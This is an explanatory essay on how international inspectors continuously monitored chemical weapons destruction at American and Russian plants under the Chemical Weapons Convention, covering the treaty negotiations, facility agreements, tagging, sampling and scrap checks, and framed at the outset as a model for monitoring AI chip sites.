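# Continuous Inspector Presence at Chemical Weapons Destruction Plants, and Its Use as a Model for AI Chip Sites

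## The treaty, the stockpiles and the duty to be present

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and obliges every member state that has such weapons to destroy them. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. Under it, international inspectors worked in shifts at each destruction plant for as long as the plant was destroying weapons. They brought their own instruments and followed the weapons through the machinery until only waste and scrap metal remained. This practice, called continuous presence, went on for years at a time in Russia and the United States. Artificial intelligence has no such treaty, but published proposals for one would put AI chips at declared sites under outside monitoring. People have already had to make that kind of monitoring work at the chemical plants.

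The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Convention through three bodies. The Conference, where all member states meet, takes the main decisions. The Executive Council, made up of 41 states, oversees the permanent staff and approves the inspection plan for each destruction plant. The Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. Inspectors therefore work for the organisation and not for any government, which mattered a good deal at plants where the outside government most interested in the work was the host's old Cold War rival.

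Eight member states declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. South Korea never announced its stockpile, and OPCW documents refer to it only as "a State Party". The eight declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent in total. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together about 94 percent of the total, so the history of continuous presence is mostly about Russian and American plants. Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons on 27 September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023. Both finished years after the Convention's final deadline.

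### Depots, plants and old factories

The weapons were first stored in guarded depots full of shells, rockets, bombs and bulk containers. Once a state had declared a depot, it could move weapons out only to destroy them. Inspectors visited from time to time, on 48 hours' notice and on dates that the Secretariat kept unpredictable. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they had to make sure that nobody removed weapons undetected.

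A destruction plant takes chemical weapons apart and destroys their contents. It has its own holding area for weapons about to be destroyed, and the plant's inspection rules cover this area for as long as it contains weapons.

States had to declare and close their former production facilities, where they had once made the agent or filled munitions with it, and then either destroy them or get permission to convert them to peaceful use. The drafters had earlier wanted a stricter rule. In 1988 they agreed that owners must destroy these factories and could not convert them, according to Bernauer (1990) in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Some could first serve temporarily as destruction plants. A closed factory changes slowly, so inspectors could check on it by visiting.

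Each state decides how to destroy its weapons, but it may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. States used three main methods.

The United States' *Exemples de procédures d'inspection sur place pour vérifier la destruction de stocks* (1983), a working paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, describes two ways of incinerating agent, or burning it in a furnace, at a pilot plant on the Tooele army depot in Utah. In one, shells went into the furnace on a tray with the agent still inside them. A first chamber, at 600 to 900°F (roughly 315 to 480°C), turned the agent to vapour, and separate burners destroyed the vapour at much higher temperatures. The empty steel then baked at 1,000°F or more for one to four hours. In the other, a machine drained the shells first and injected the liquid into a furnace. The American delegation liked incineration partly for arms control reasons.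 It breaks the bond between carbon and phosphorus characteristic of nerve agents, so nobody can turn the leftover salts back into a weapon.

Neutralisation means mixing the drained agent with water or a reagent such as sodium hydroxide, which breaks it down into a far less toxic liquid that needs further treatment. The Tooele plant's designers had planned to neutralise the nerve agent sarin, but their trials led them to burn it instead. Russia relied mainly on neutralisation, and the last two American plants used it too.

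Explosive destruction is for rounds that are too corroded or damaged for machines to take apart. Operators seal the round in a thick steel vessel and blow it open with explosive charges, and in some designs they then pump in chemicals to neutralise the agent. Even a small unit like this can count as a separate destruction plant. The Explosive Destruction System at Pueblo, Colorado, had its own facility agreement, the document in which the OPCW and a state set the inspection procedures for one site. The OPCW's *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018) concerns that agreement.

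### The wording of the duty

Article IV of the Convention requires a possessor state to open its destruction plants and their storage areas to on-site inspection and monitoring with instruments. Part IV(A) of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, sets out the details.

Under paragraph 50, inspectors are to confirm the identity and quantity of the weapons that the state is about to destroy, and then confirm that it has destroyed them. In 1983, a decade before the treaty, the United States delegation wrote that negotiators already agreed on nearly the same wording. The 1983 version included an explanation, missing from paragraph 50, that inspectors should confirm that the treatment had destroyed the material completely and that nobody had diverted any of it on the way.

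The gloss survives in paragraph 66, where the stated aim is assurance that no weapons are diverted and that the process has run to its end. To that end inspectors have the right to verify seven things "through their physical presence and monitoring with on-site instruments":

- the receipt of weapons at the plant;
- the holding area, and the type and quantity of weapons in it;
- the type and quantity of weapons going through destruction;
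- the process of destruction;
- the end-product;
- the mutilation of metal parts;
- the integrity of the process and of the plant as a whole.

The last item seems to be a catch-all. It would cover a hidden pipe or an unexplained door even if every upstream count was correct.

Paragraph 65 gives inspectors access "during the entire active phase of destruction". An active phase is a period in which a plant is destroying weapons, and a plant could have several, with gaps between them.

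These two paragraphs give inspectors rights, but neither uses the phrase "continuous presence" or requires the Secretariat to keep someone on site at all hours. Paragraph 59 comes closest to such a requirement. It says each facility agreement must provide for "continuous monitoring with on-site instruments and physical presence of inspectors", though it is debatable whether "continuous" applies to "physical presence". The 1989 draft was more explicit. Bernauer summarised it as including the continuous presence of inspectors, plus instruments, at all locations where states destroyed chemical weapons. Round-the-clock inspection therefore rests on an uninterrupted right of access, which the OPCW chose to use in full.

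### Why a later visit would come too late

Shells stored in a depot are easy to recount. An inspector can count them, seal the door and count them again a year later. If the seal is intact and the number is the same, little can have happened in between.

Inspectors can count intact shells, but a destruction plant takes them apart. Workers unpack each shell, and machines remove its explosives, which go to a furnace. The agent may drain into a tank with the contents of hundreds of other shells. The process leaves exhaust gas, drums of salt and pieces of steel. An inspector who arrives a month later cannot tell from these how many shells went in, or whether some of the agent left the tank by another route.

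The Tooele paper shows how little time there can be for checking. It proposed sampling nerve agent immediately before it entered the furnace, because the agent was already decomposing by the time its vapour reached the first burner, and after that there was none left to identify. Most of the steel casings, however, came out of the furnace largely intact, so somebody had to see them sawn, crushed or pierced, or the owner might refill them.

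Sensors can do some of this monitoring, such as weighing, counting and sampling, and the United States delegation proposed many of them. It still called the continuous presence of inspectors "essential" during destruction operations, because some of the work was visual surveillance and because someone had to make sure that the automatic samplers and analysers were working properly. The paper also describes how simple it would be to cheat an instrument. A person could falsify a weighing by pressing on the scale, and tamper-proof casings and authenticated data would not prevent this, because the scale would be correctly reporting the force on it. An inspector or a camera therefore has to watch the scale.

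However, the American claim was narrower than "day and night". The Tooele plant ran for ten hours a day, spent ten on maintenance and stood idle for four. The delegation wanted at least two inspectors on the operating shift and at least one on the maintenance shift. For the idle hours it accepted cameras instead, including motion-activated ones.

### How the negotiators came to accept it

For most of the 1970s an arrangement like this could not be agreed, because the Soviet Union and its allies would not give foreign inspectors a right to enter their territory. According to Bernauer, their 1972 draft treaty provided for no international verification beyond consultations among the parties and, as a last resort, an appeal to the UN Security Council. By 1979 Moscow had accepted that a state could request an on-site inspection, but held that the state receiving the request could refuse. Western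 governments would not accept any treaty without mandatory inspection. They argued that chemical weapons, unlike the biological weapons that a 1972 treaty had banned without inspections, were militarily useful, so states could gain by cheating. Bernauer advised some scepticism about this argument, because the weapons' military value also made armed forces reluctant to give them up.

In 1982 Moscow agreed for the first time to systematic on-site inspection of the destruction of stockpiles, meaning routine inspection that needed no special request. In February 1984 it agreed that this inspection could be continuous. The Christian Science Monitor's *As US, Soviets talk, chemical weapons 'club' grows* called the acceptance of inspectors on Soviet soil "a major step for the Kremlin". Other disputes, above all over surprise inspections of undeclared places, continued for years. But the political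 obstacle to inspection at the destruction plants had largely gone by the spring of 1984, though technical experts still disagreed about whether continuous presence was worth the trouble.

Sweden had raised the doubt that January. Its delegation concluded from the American description of Tooele that a plant needed continuous inspection if it had been built without verification in mind. The Swedes thought engineers could modify such a plant so that sensors and periodic visits would be enough, with a small risk of missing something. Verification would be more reliable still at a plant designed for it from the start. Inspectors would come for the start-up, for long stoppages and repairs, and for a number of unannounced visits each year, while the instruments sent their readings over tamper-proof lines. The Swedes conceded that much technical work had to come first. Their point was still a serious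 one, because they saw continuous presence as a remedy for badly prepared plants, while the Americans had treated it as a requirement of destruction itself.

Other delegations leaned towards the stricter view. France wanted an international agency to monitor continuously on site. In March 1984 the Netherlands outlined a future inspectorate that assumed resident inspectors at the destruction plants, and it was worried about how to recruit people for remote postings. A working group's report of April 1985 provided for continuous inspection of the most poisonous agents and of the draining and destruction of munitions. It recorded differing views on less toxic chemicals, for which some delegations thought a quota of inspections or a check at key stages would be enough.

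The fullest attempt to settle the matter by argument is the Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), which the University of Saskatchewan carried out under contract. The university's team listed every verification method it could think of for each task, from satellites to resident inspectors, and then eliminated those that could not do the job. For destruction plants, it ruled out watching from a distance or from outside the fence early on, because observers there could not check the blueprints or the process, rule out a hidden store, or compare what went into the plant with what came out (a material balance). They would also have to watch 24 hours a day. The team judged instruments inside the plant more useful but warned that they would not remove the need for inspectors. Staff would have to install and service the equipment,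 and in a few cases those visits might be more intrusive than ordinary inspections.

The options left on the Canadian Government's shortlist depended on the type of plant. For plants that would destroy large amounts and could easily take instruments, the study allowed "continuous or random" inspection. For plants that would handle small amounts in a short time, or were unsuitable for instruments, it allowed only continuous inspection. Sensors are worth their cost at a large plant that will run for years, while at a small one it is simpler to have inspectors stay on site.

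The technical case for keeping inspectors at every plant all the time was good but not conclusive. The Canadian authors, who had studied the question more closely than most, left open the possibility of less than continuous presence at the plants where most of the tonnage would go. The delegations rejected that option, and by the end of 1989 the draft required inspectors and instruments at every place of destruction. Bernauer reported preliminary agreement on most of the provisions. In June 1990 the two main possessors signed a bilateral agreement to destroy the vast bulk of their declared stocks, again with on-site inspection (Zagaris 1990, *US.-Soviet Union Reach Agreement on Chemical Arms*). The Convention opened for signature in January 1993. The hope of saving labour with instruments still influenced paragraph 68, which tells inspectors to use suitably authenticated data from the plant's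 own routine operations, to the extent that such data meets their needs.

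## Agreeing the inspection plan before a plant starts

Inspectors can use a plant's own gauges only if they know which ones to trust, and they have to find that out before the first weapon arrives. The Convention therefore gives the possessor state and the Secretariat most of a year to settle the arrangements. The rules are in paragraphs 29 to 35 and 51 to 60 of Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes in full. For an imagined plant that is to start destroying nerve agent on 1 January 2030, the latest dates would be these:

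| Latest date | Days before start | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2029 | 360 | The state sends the Secretariat detailed information about the plant |
| 6 April 2029 | 270 | The Secretariat gives the state a draft inspection plan |
| 6 May 2029 | 240 | The Secretariat makes its initial visit |
| 5 July 2029 | 180 | The Executive Council finishes its review of the plan |
| 2 November 2029 | 60 | Inspectors gain access to test their equipment |

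### What the state hands over

Under paragraph 29, the state must send its destruction plan for each year at least 60 days before that year begins. The plan covers how much of each type of weapon each plant will destroy, the dates between which it will do so, and when it will stand idle.

The "detailed facility information" in paragraph 31 is a much larger package, with twelve headings. The state must supply drawings of the site, process, pipes and instruments. It must describe the equipment that drains, stores and destroys the agent and the equipment that destroys the casings, and give flow rates, temperatures, pressures and the plant's capacity for each type of weapon. It must also describe the end products and where they go, the holding area, the safety and medical measures, and the rooms where the inspectors will live and work. Paragraph 32 adds the operating manuals, the laboratory's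 quality manuals and the environmental permits.

The treaty left the deadline for all this to the Conference. A chart in the OPCW's *Deadlines for Submission of the Information Specified in Part IV (A)* (1997) gives it as 360 days before the start for Category 1 weapons, a class that includes nerve agents and mustard. According to the same decision, the Secretariat wanted the state to give the plant's coordinates to the nearest second of arc (about 30 metres on the ground) and, for each waste product, the chemical name, structural formula and percentage of the waste stream. It also wanted a floor plan of the inspectors' quarters showing the size and function of each room.

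Inspectors can compare numbers like these with what they later see. If a line with a capacity of 40 shells an hour processes only 25 an hour for a week, they have a reason to ask why. Under paragraph 33, the state must also promptly report any development that could affect inspection.

Sweden argued in 1984 that engineers should design plants with verification in mind, and the treaty partly adopts this idea. Paragraph 14 obliges the state to build and run each plant so that inspectors can verify the process. Paragraph 35 lets the Secretariat consult the state about the design after reviewing the drawings, if it sees a need. But a plant due to start in 360 days is probably already standing. At that stage the state can still add a camera or a sampling tap, but it is much less likely to move a pipe.

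### The draft plan, the visit and the Council

In the imagined case, the Secretariat has 90 days to turn the drawings into a draft plan, and it may have to write the plan before any of its staff have seen the plant. The visit, which can come a month later, is meant to let the inspectors get to know the plant and judge whether the plan would work there.

The OPCW's *Guidelines on Detailed Procedures for Verification and for the Conduct of Inspections* (1997) list what inspectors may do on their visit before a plant starts, though they need not do everything on the list or follow its order. They confirm the plant's location, using satellite positioning if they choose, compare the building with the drawings, and check the integrity of the system that carries agent from one stage to the next. They discuss with the state's representatives where to take samples and whether closed-circuit television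 could help inspectors watch the process. They also judge whether the process can reach its proposed end-point, the step at which a weapon counts as destroyed. The holding area may contain no more weapons than the plant can destroy in one week of normal operation, and the rules for storage depots apply to anything larger.

If the state objects to the draft, it negotiates with the Secretariat, and anything they cannot resolve goes to the Executive Council. An agreed plan also goes to the Council, with the Secretariat's recommendation. The Council considers whether the plan meets the aims of verification and is efficient and practical. If none of the Council's 41 members objects, the plan takes effect. A single objection delays the plan without rejecting it. The Council then consults the possessor state and refers any remaining difficulty to the Conference.

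The timetable has little slack for this. Only 60 days separate the latest date for the visit from the date by which the Council should finish, and the Council meets in sessions. The OPCW's *Arrangement for the Destruction at the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Mobile Destruction Facility* (2010) came out of a session that ended on 2 July, just early enough for the imagined plant. The 2018 session at which the OPCW reported changes to the Pueblo agreement opened on 10 July, which would have been too late. The Conference normally meets once a year, so a dispute that reached it could easily last past the planned start date, and paragraphs 53 to 58 contain no fallback for that case. The drafters may have seen the problem, because they wrote that the Council's review "should" be complete by the 180-day mark but used "shall" for the draft plan and the visit.

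Both sides had reasons to settle. A possessor state that quarrelled over cameras left itself less time to meet its destruction deadline, and the Secretariat probably did not want to be blamed for a finished plant standing idle.

States have also compressed the sequence. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and other countries agreed to destroy its most dangerous chemicals outside Syria. On the timetable that The Trench (2013), a disarmament website, set out, the host countries' plant information, the agreed verification plans and the draft facility agreements were all due by the same date, 1 March 2014. So the long lead times are not technically necessary. Syria's stockpile was small, though, and several governments were intent on getting rid of it. The process took longer in a more ordinary recent case, when Germany was preparing to destroy abandoned chemical weapons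 (weapons that one state has left on another's territory) at a disposal company in Munster. The Secretariat reported on its initial inspection of the weapons in February 2024, and the Council's decision on the OPCW's *Agreed Detailed Plan for the Verification of the Destruction of Chemical Weapons* (2024) followed on 9 October.

From 2 November 2029 at the latest, inspectors could enter the imagined plant to supervise the installation of their equipment, test it and carry out a final engineering review. They would compare the finished process with the latest drawings, calibrate the laboratory instruments, check the sampling points and judge whether the start date was realistic. If the tests went badly, the state and the Secretariat could still agree to change the inspection arrangements.

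### What a facility agreement settles

The results go into the facility agreement, which includes the inspection plan. The Conference could not agree on a standard text in 1999 and adopted one in May 2000, three years after the Convention entered into force. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) has 19 sections and 28 attachments, most of which are blank forms for the two sides to fill in for each plant. If the agreement conflicts with the Convention, the Convention prevails.

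Much of the model covers practical arrangements. The state provides lodging, meals, transport, interpreters, medical care and an office that the inspectors may seal. Where the plant's layout allows, equipment in that office records readings from the instruments inside the plant. One attachment has blanks for the site's working hours, the plant's working hours, and the inspection work that local staff can support outside those hours. New arrivals must complete any missing safety training within 72 hours, and they may not leave the inspectors' offices to inspect the plant until they have done so.

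Inspectors have "unimpeded access" to the holding area and the destruction process, subject to safety restrictions. Attachments set out how inspectors enter each area, which kinds of departing vehicle they may search, and where they may have samples taken. Other attachments cover the acceptable forms of end-product and how much toxic chemical may remain in it. The plant must produce routine records within 24 hours of a request, in whatever format it already keeps them.

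The state may refuse an inspection activity that it thinks would endanger the plant, its staff or the inspectors. It must then explain why and offer another way to reach the same result. The inspectors record the refusal, the explanation and their own comments in the final report. This seems sensible for a plant that holds nerve agent. A state could abuse the rule, but each abuse would leave a written record for the Secretariat.

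The provisions on instruments favour the state more. Inspectors have the right to place equipment in the holding area, the disassembly area, the areas where the plant destroys agent and casings, and the waste areas, but only "subject to the agreement of the inspected State Party". This makes it closer to a right to ask. They may put tamper-proof seals on their equipment without asking, but they need the state's consent for tamper-proof boxes. If they later decide they need more instruments, they must get consent again, wait for a stoppage, and avoid delaying the restart. The state's own people install the instruments while the inspectors watch. The months before the start matter so much because a state waiting for approval of its plan has more reason to agree than it will have once the plant is running.

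The model also limits continuous presence during scheduled shutdowns. The team may stay if the shutdown will last no longer than the number of days specified in each agreement, and it may choose to do less during that time. If the team has left or cut back its work, the state must give at least 14 days' notice before destruction resumes.

Changes to the main text need the Council's approval, as the original agreement did. Authorised representatives of the two sides can agree changes to most attachments in writing. Either side then has 30 days to withdraw its consent, and the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, informs the Council. A plant that changes its process can therefore usually have its inspection procedures updated without the Council's approval.

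### Plants already running in 1997

Two large American plants could not follow this timetable because they were already destroying weapons when the Convention entered into force. One was on Johnston Atoll, a US possession in the Pacific. The other was the full-scale plant at Tooele, which succeeded the pilot plant that the American delegation had described in 1983. For the first 390 days, Paragraph 51 allowed transitional arrangements that had to verify the destruction without hampering it.

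The OPCW's *Recommendations for Guidelines for Transitional Verification Arrangements* (1997) set the schedule in days after the Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The state had to supply its plant information by 29 May and receive the initial visit by 8 June. A temporary agreement was due by 28 June, and inspectors were to be on site from 28 July. The permanent facility agreement was due by 25 November, two and a half years before the Conference adopted the model for it. The normal rules applied from 24 May 1998.

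Inspectors made their initial visit to Tooele from 1 to 4 June 1997, meeting the deadline and staying within the five-day limit that paragraph 55 sets for such visits. The same paragraph caps the team at 15 people and exempts the state from decontaminating a working plant before the visit. The schedule still allowed a plant to run without resident inspectors for the first three months of the Convention, and they arrived only a month after the temporary agreement was in place.

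Installing monitoring instruments at a working plant can mean stopping it. Under paragraph 60, the state must halt destruction for the shortest time that installation and testing require, up to a maximum of 60 days. A new plant loses no operating time because the same 60 days fall before it opens. For a running plant, the limit was a compromise between the inspectors' need to test their equipment and everyone's interest in getting rid of the weapons. In the transitional period, inspectors could also rely on monitoring equipment the state had already installed and supplement it with their own.

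### Escorts and secrets

Under the model agreement, inspectors may communicate with plant staff only through the state's designated representative. They may hold interviews, but under arrangements the state has agreed to. An operator who noticed something odd therefore had no approved way to tell an inspector in private.

In the United States the escorts come from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense. The Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention inspection a success* describes them accompanying the OPCW team that made the last stockpile inspection at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, in August 2023. Escorts arrange access, keep the foreign inspectors safe around explosives and nerve agent, and keep them away from anything else on the military base. The model requires the state to have a representative whom the team leader can reach at all times,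 in person or, exceptionally, by telephone, so a missing escort is not supposed to cause delay.

The rules on documents and photographs follow the same pattern. Representatives of the state or the plant take all photographs at the inspectors' request, shooting two identical pictures in a row with an instant camera that the inspection team supplies. The state may object to cameras in particular areas for safety reasons, but it must explain why in writing and propose an alternative. Papers not attached to the team's preliminary findings may leave the site only with the state's specific permission. Each agreement can also list information that stays in a container neither side can open alone. If the state's answer to a question about a building or object does not satisfy the inspectors, they can have the building or object photographed and include the unresolved question in their findings.

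Outsiders cannot easily judge how much friction this caused, because refusals and unresolved questions go into inspection reports, which the OPCW treats as confidential.

### The inspections that never came

Under their bilateral agreement of June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union had expected to inspect each other's destruction plants. Article IV of the Convention allowed for such arrangements by letting the Council limit the OPCW to "complementary" measures at a plant where bilateral inspectors were already working.

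The OPCW's *Criteria for the Applicability and Sufficiency of Bilateral/Multilateral Verification Procedures* (1997) set strict conditions for bilateral schemes. The Council had to judge whether a scheme was consistent with the Convention, comprehensive and effective, and the states running it had to prove that it was effective. They had to provide an initial visit, systematic monitoring and a facility agreement for each plant, and to send their inspection reports to the Director-General about as fast as the OPCW's own inspectors would. If the Council doubted the scheme, it could order full OPCW inspection instead. A government outside the arrangement would have wanted a safeguard like this, since two states that inspect only each other might agree to overlook each other's lapses.

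The Council never applied these criteria to the American and Russian plants, because the 1990 agreement never entered into force. The Secretariat had to carry out full inspections at these plants, where it might have had only a supplementary role. By about 2001 it had made 340 visits and inspections at the US military's chemical weapons sites alone. The agreement's failure also left the possessor states liable for the cost of full verification, whereas all member states would have shared the cost of complementary measures.

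## Following a weapon from arrival to scrap

Pueblo, in Colorado, and Kizner, in Russia's Udmurt Republic, both destroyed artillery rounds mainly by neutralisation, but at very different speeds. Pueblo's 780,078 rounds held 2,371 tonnes of mustard, about 3 kg each, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2013). The work there ran from March 2015 to 22 June 2023, according to *Completion of Chemical Agent Destruction* by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which supplies the American escorts. Kizner had about 2.2 million munitions and four different agents, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2016). It operated from December 2013 to September 2017 and destroyed an average of nearly 1,600 munitions a day.

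Inspectors could not examine every munition. Pueblo was destroying only about 300 a day in early 2019, but the usual team at an American plant was five people, according to DTRA, and they had to cover every hour of the day. The procedures therefore rely on counting weapons, examining a few closely and taking many instrument readings.

Each plant had its own verification plan. The Council's decision on Kizner, the OPCW's *Agreed Detailed Plan for Verification of the Destruction* (2014), approves the plan without reproducing it. The decision is dated 6 March 2014, about three months after the plant started work and well past the 180-day limit for the Council's review. Similarly, inspectors at Maradykovsky, another Russian plant, had earlier worked from a plan and a facility agreement that the Council had not yet approved (OPCW, 2007).

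The public model facility agreement sets out the general procedures. The OPCW has also published a completed set of attachments for mobile units in China that were to destroy weapons abandoned by Japan. Inspectors were to visit those units from time to time instead of being stationed there, so the attachments are only a rough guide to Pueblo and Kizner, but they include practical details that the model leaves blank.

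### From the depot to the plant gate

The journey to the plant was short, since the Pueblo plant stands inside the Pueblo depot and Russia built its plants close to existing depots. Paragraph 61 of the Verification Annex, as numbered in the online copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires the state to notify the inspection team's leader in writing at least four hours before each shipment leaves. The notice must state the depot, the expected times of departure and arrival, the means of transport, the type and quantity of weapons, and whether inspectors have tagged any of them. One notice can cover several shipments, and the state must promptly give written notice of any change.

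Four hours is long enough to get an inspector to the unloading point but too short to bring one to the depot from abroad, and the OPCW had no resident inspectors at depots. The OPCW's model agreement gives inspectors the right to seal the transit containers in which weapons arrive. As worded, this right seems to cover a load only from its arrival until someone opens the container, not during the trip.

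Inspectors check the trip from depot to plant by comparing shipping records with counts at each end. Suppose a depot holds 10,000 shells and a truck leaves with 1,000 of them, but only 990 reach the plant. If the shipping notice listed 1,000, inspectors will find the shortage when they count the shells on arrival. If it listed 990, the depot should still have 9,010 shells, but inspectors will find only 9,000 at their next visit. The Garrard Central Record reported that in April 2021 inspectors at the Blue Grass depot accounted for every stored weapon and reviewed the paperwork on all munitions shipped to the plant since the previous October. To hide the missing ten shells, a state would also have to deceive the inspectors at the depot, or have left the shells out of its original declaration. However, a loss could go undetected for months, since the previous inspection at Blue Grass had taken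 place six months earlier.

### Counting the weapons in

For each sealed container, the state tells the inspectors how many munitions are inside, their calibre and military designation, and which agent they contain. The seal stays on until plant staff open the container, and inspectors can then count the contents. Inspectors may also photograph their seals and tags for their records.

Under the OPCW's procedures for China, seals normally go at eye level, on the side of a door or gate opposite the hinges. The host's staff apply them while inspectors watch, and both sides log the time and place. Nobody may remove a seal without the agreement of both sides, except in an emergency. If a worker breaks one by accident, the plant must report it immediately.

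Arrivals at Pueblo were hard to count because some rounds arrived twice. More than 125,000 of them were in boxes together with their propelling charges, which the automated machinery could not handle efficiently. Technicians took the charges out and put the projectiles on pallets. DVIDS's *B-Roll Captions Pueblo Colorado Chemical Weapons Destruction Video*, a US military caption sheet, describes the projectiles then going back to the depot to await destruction. A team that counted only arrivals would have counted these rounds twice, so it had to record departures as well. The procedures for China cover a similar case. If a plant could not process a weapon and had to return it to storage, inspectors could ask to identify and count it before it moved.

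Workers at the Pueblo plant boxed the propelling charges and shipped them to Anniston, Alabama, where a detonation chamber destroyed them under OPCW verification. The OPCW's *Visit by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2019), a report on a tour of the plant, describes this process. Part of a weapon could therefore cross several states before being destroyed.

### Tags in the holding area

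At Pueblo's 2019 rate, the one-week limit on a holding area would have been about 2,100 rounds. Inspectors can recount the stock there whenever they like, within the safety rules, but a recount cannot show whether a shell contains mustard or water.

To follow a weapon through the plant, inspectors may choose any munition in the holding area, or earlier in the depot, and attach a unique tag that shows whether anyone has tried to remove or alter it. The plant must then allow a sample from that munition as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of destruction operations. In practice, sampling happens once the machinery has opened the shell. Because inspectors choose the munition, the state cannot prepare a few good shells for them to find.

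Tagging shells at random is a good way to catch large-scale substitution, but it can easily miss the loss of a handful. Suppose a state has replaced 50 shells in a batch of 1,000 with dummies full of water. If inspectors tag 20 shells at random, they have about a 64 percent chance of picking at least one dummy. With 60 tags, the chance rises to about 95 percent. If there are only five dummies, however, 20 tags give inspectors only about a 10 percent chance of picking one.

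The analysis usually happens in the plant's laboratory. Inspectors may monitor it and receive samples taken at their request if they need them. Chemists commonly identify an agent with a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, and a mass spectrometer, which identifies each component from the masses of its fragments. To check the equipment's accuracy, they need reference samples of real agent, and the model agreement has a place for rules on storing them safely. Inspectors who supervise this work must be chemists. The OPCW's laboratory trained three new analytical chemists for the inspectorate in 2009, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010).

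Identification mattered more at Kizner than at Pueblo, where every round should have contained mustard. Kizner planned to finish destroying its sarin munitions in 2016, then those containing soman and VX (two other nerve agents), and finally 30,623 projectiles of lewisite, a blistering agent. The laboratory therefore had to be ready for several chemicals, and a shell from the wrong group would have made both the plant's chemistry and the inspectors' totals wrong.

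### Opening and emptying the shell

At Pueblo, robots first removed the fuze and the burster, the explosive charge that breaks a shell open. In a second building, other robots opened the steel body and washed the mustard out with pressurised water. The mixture then went through pipes to the room where the plant neutralised it.

Inspectors could hardly stand next to this machinery, so they needed cameras and process readings. A camera can show a shell entering the machine with its markings intact and an empty body coming out, but not how much liquid came out of the shell. A plant that drains its agent undiluted can measure the amount by putting the collecting tank on load cells, which convert weight into an electrical signal, or by putting a flow meter in the pipe. At Pueblo, the weight of the liquid in the tank included the water, so calculating the weight of the mustard also required its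 concentration, and an error in either figure would carry through to the result.

It is unclear exactly which devices inspectors relied on at each plant. The model agreement allows inspectors to check pressure, temperature and the concentration of solvents and reagents, but it leaves the list of instruments for each plant to fill in. Load cells and flow meters are the obvious tools for measuring drained agent, but the published procedures do not show whether Pueblo or Kizner used them for inspection.

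At this stage, some agent can stay behind in the shell without anyone intending to cheat. X-ray examination at Blue Grass in 2011 found that the mustard in a significant number of its 155 mm projectiles had turned partly solid. The automated plant there could not process these projectiles, so the United States chose a detonation chamber instead.

The other danger is an unlisted pipe, which could divert agent to a hidden tank before it reached the official one. A gauge on the official tank would show less agent than expected, and the operator could blame the difference on residue. Inspectors guard against this mainly by walking through the plant, comparing it with its drawings, and putting seals on agreed points. The model lets them inspect the buildings and processes periodically. Inspectors may not operate any part of a plant themselves, so they have to ask the state's representative to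 arrange any particular operation they want to see.

### The reactor and the detonation chamber

Pueblo neutralised its mustard with hot water and a caustic solution. The resulting liquid, called hydrolysate, stayed in place until analysis confirmed that the mustard was gone. It then went to large tanks of microbes, which broke it down further and left brine and sludge.

While the liquid was held before release, inspectors could watch someone take the sample, follow it to the laboratory and see the result. The temperature and reagent readings should agree with that result, since a reactor that ran too cold or short of caustic would probably leave some agent intact. A clean sample is not conclusive if the tank is badly mixed, because the sample may have missed a layer containing agent. Someone could also send the laboratory a sample from the wrong tank, so inspectors have good reason to watch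 the sampling as well as read the result.

Russia divided the chemical process into two stages. First a reagent destroyed the agent, and later the plant treated the resulting liquid, called the reaction mass, as The Interpreter's *Procedure for Destroying Chemical Weapons* describes. Kizner stored reaction masses in bulk containers in one area, and evaporated and dried waste water in a separate building. This arrangement helps inspectors because a stored container is easier to count, seal and sample than liquid moving through pipes. But it also creates a second stockpile that someone has to watch until the last treatment is over. Whether a weapon counted as destroyed before that treatment became a separate dispute.

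Detonation chambers changed the checks much more. Pueblo installed three for its 4.2-inch mortar rounds. A conveyor carried the rounds in a feed box to the top of the chamber and dropped them in whole. Heat made them explode or burn, which destroyed both the mustard and the explosives. American officials put the normal rate at about six rounds an hour per chamber.

Inspectors at a chamber had no drained agent to weigh or hydrolysate to sample, and their last good look at a weapon came before it went in. They therefore relied heavily on identifying and counting rounds at the entrance, possibly with the help of X-ray images. After that, they could check the chamber's temperature, the treatment of its exhaust gases, and the scrap. The quantity of agent destroyed was presumably calculated by multiplying the number of rounds by their declared contents, since nobody could measure it afterwards.

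### What comes out

After the washout, Pueblo heated the empty steel bodies to 1,000°F (about 540°C) for 15 minutes with electric induction heaters. This removed any remaining agent and made the steel safe to recycle. Temperature and time readings can show whether the plant met that standard.

They cannot show that a shell can no longer be used as one, so inspectors check separately that its body has been mutilated. The model agreement leaves the method to an attachment for each plant. Under the procedures for China, inspectors could confirm mutilation by looking at the scrap directly, by closed-circuit television, or from photographs, video recordings and documents. Looking directly is the strongest of these methods because an inspector can pick up a piece from the back of the pile, while photographs show only what the photographer chose.

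The detonation chamber simplified this check because the explosion destroyed the agent and tore many of the casings apart at the same time. But it made the pieces harder to count, which is another reason the count at the entrance had to be right.

Other material also left the plant legitimately. Pueblo recycled about 80 percent of its process water on site, but it planned to truck filtered sludge to a licensed waste facility. Someone could plausibly hide agent in a drum of sludge, or an intact casing in the scrap steel. The model agreement therefore provides for searches of departing vehicles as well as analysis of the waste, and the inspector at the gate needs the laboratory inspector's findings.

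### Using the operator's own instruments

A destruction plant has many sensors before any inspector arrives. Its operators need temperature and pressure readings to run the process, and agent alarms for their own safety. Paragraph 68 covers inspectors' use of this routine data and requires authentication, meaning evidence that the data are genuine and unaltered.

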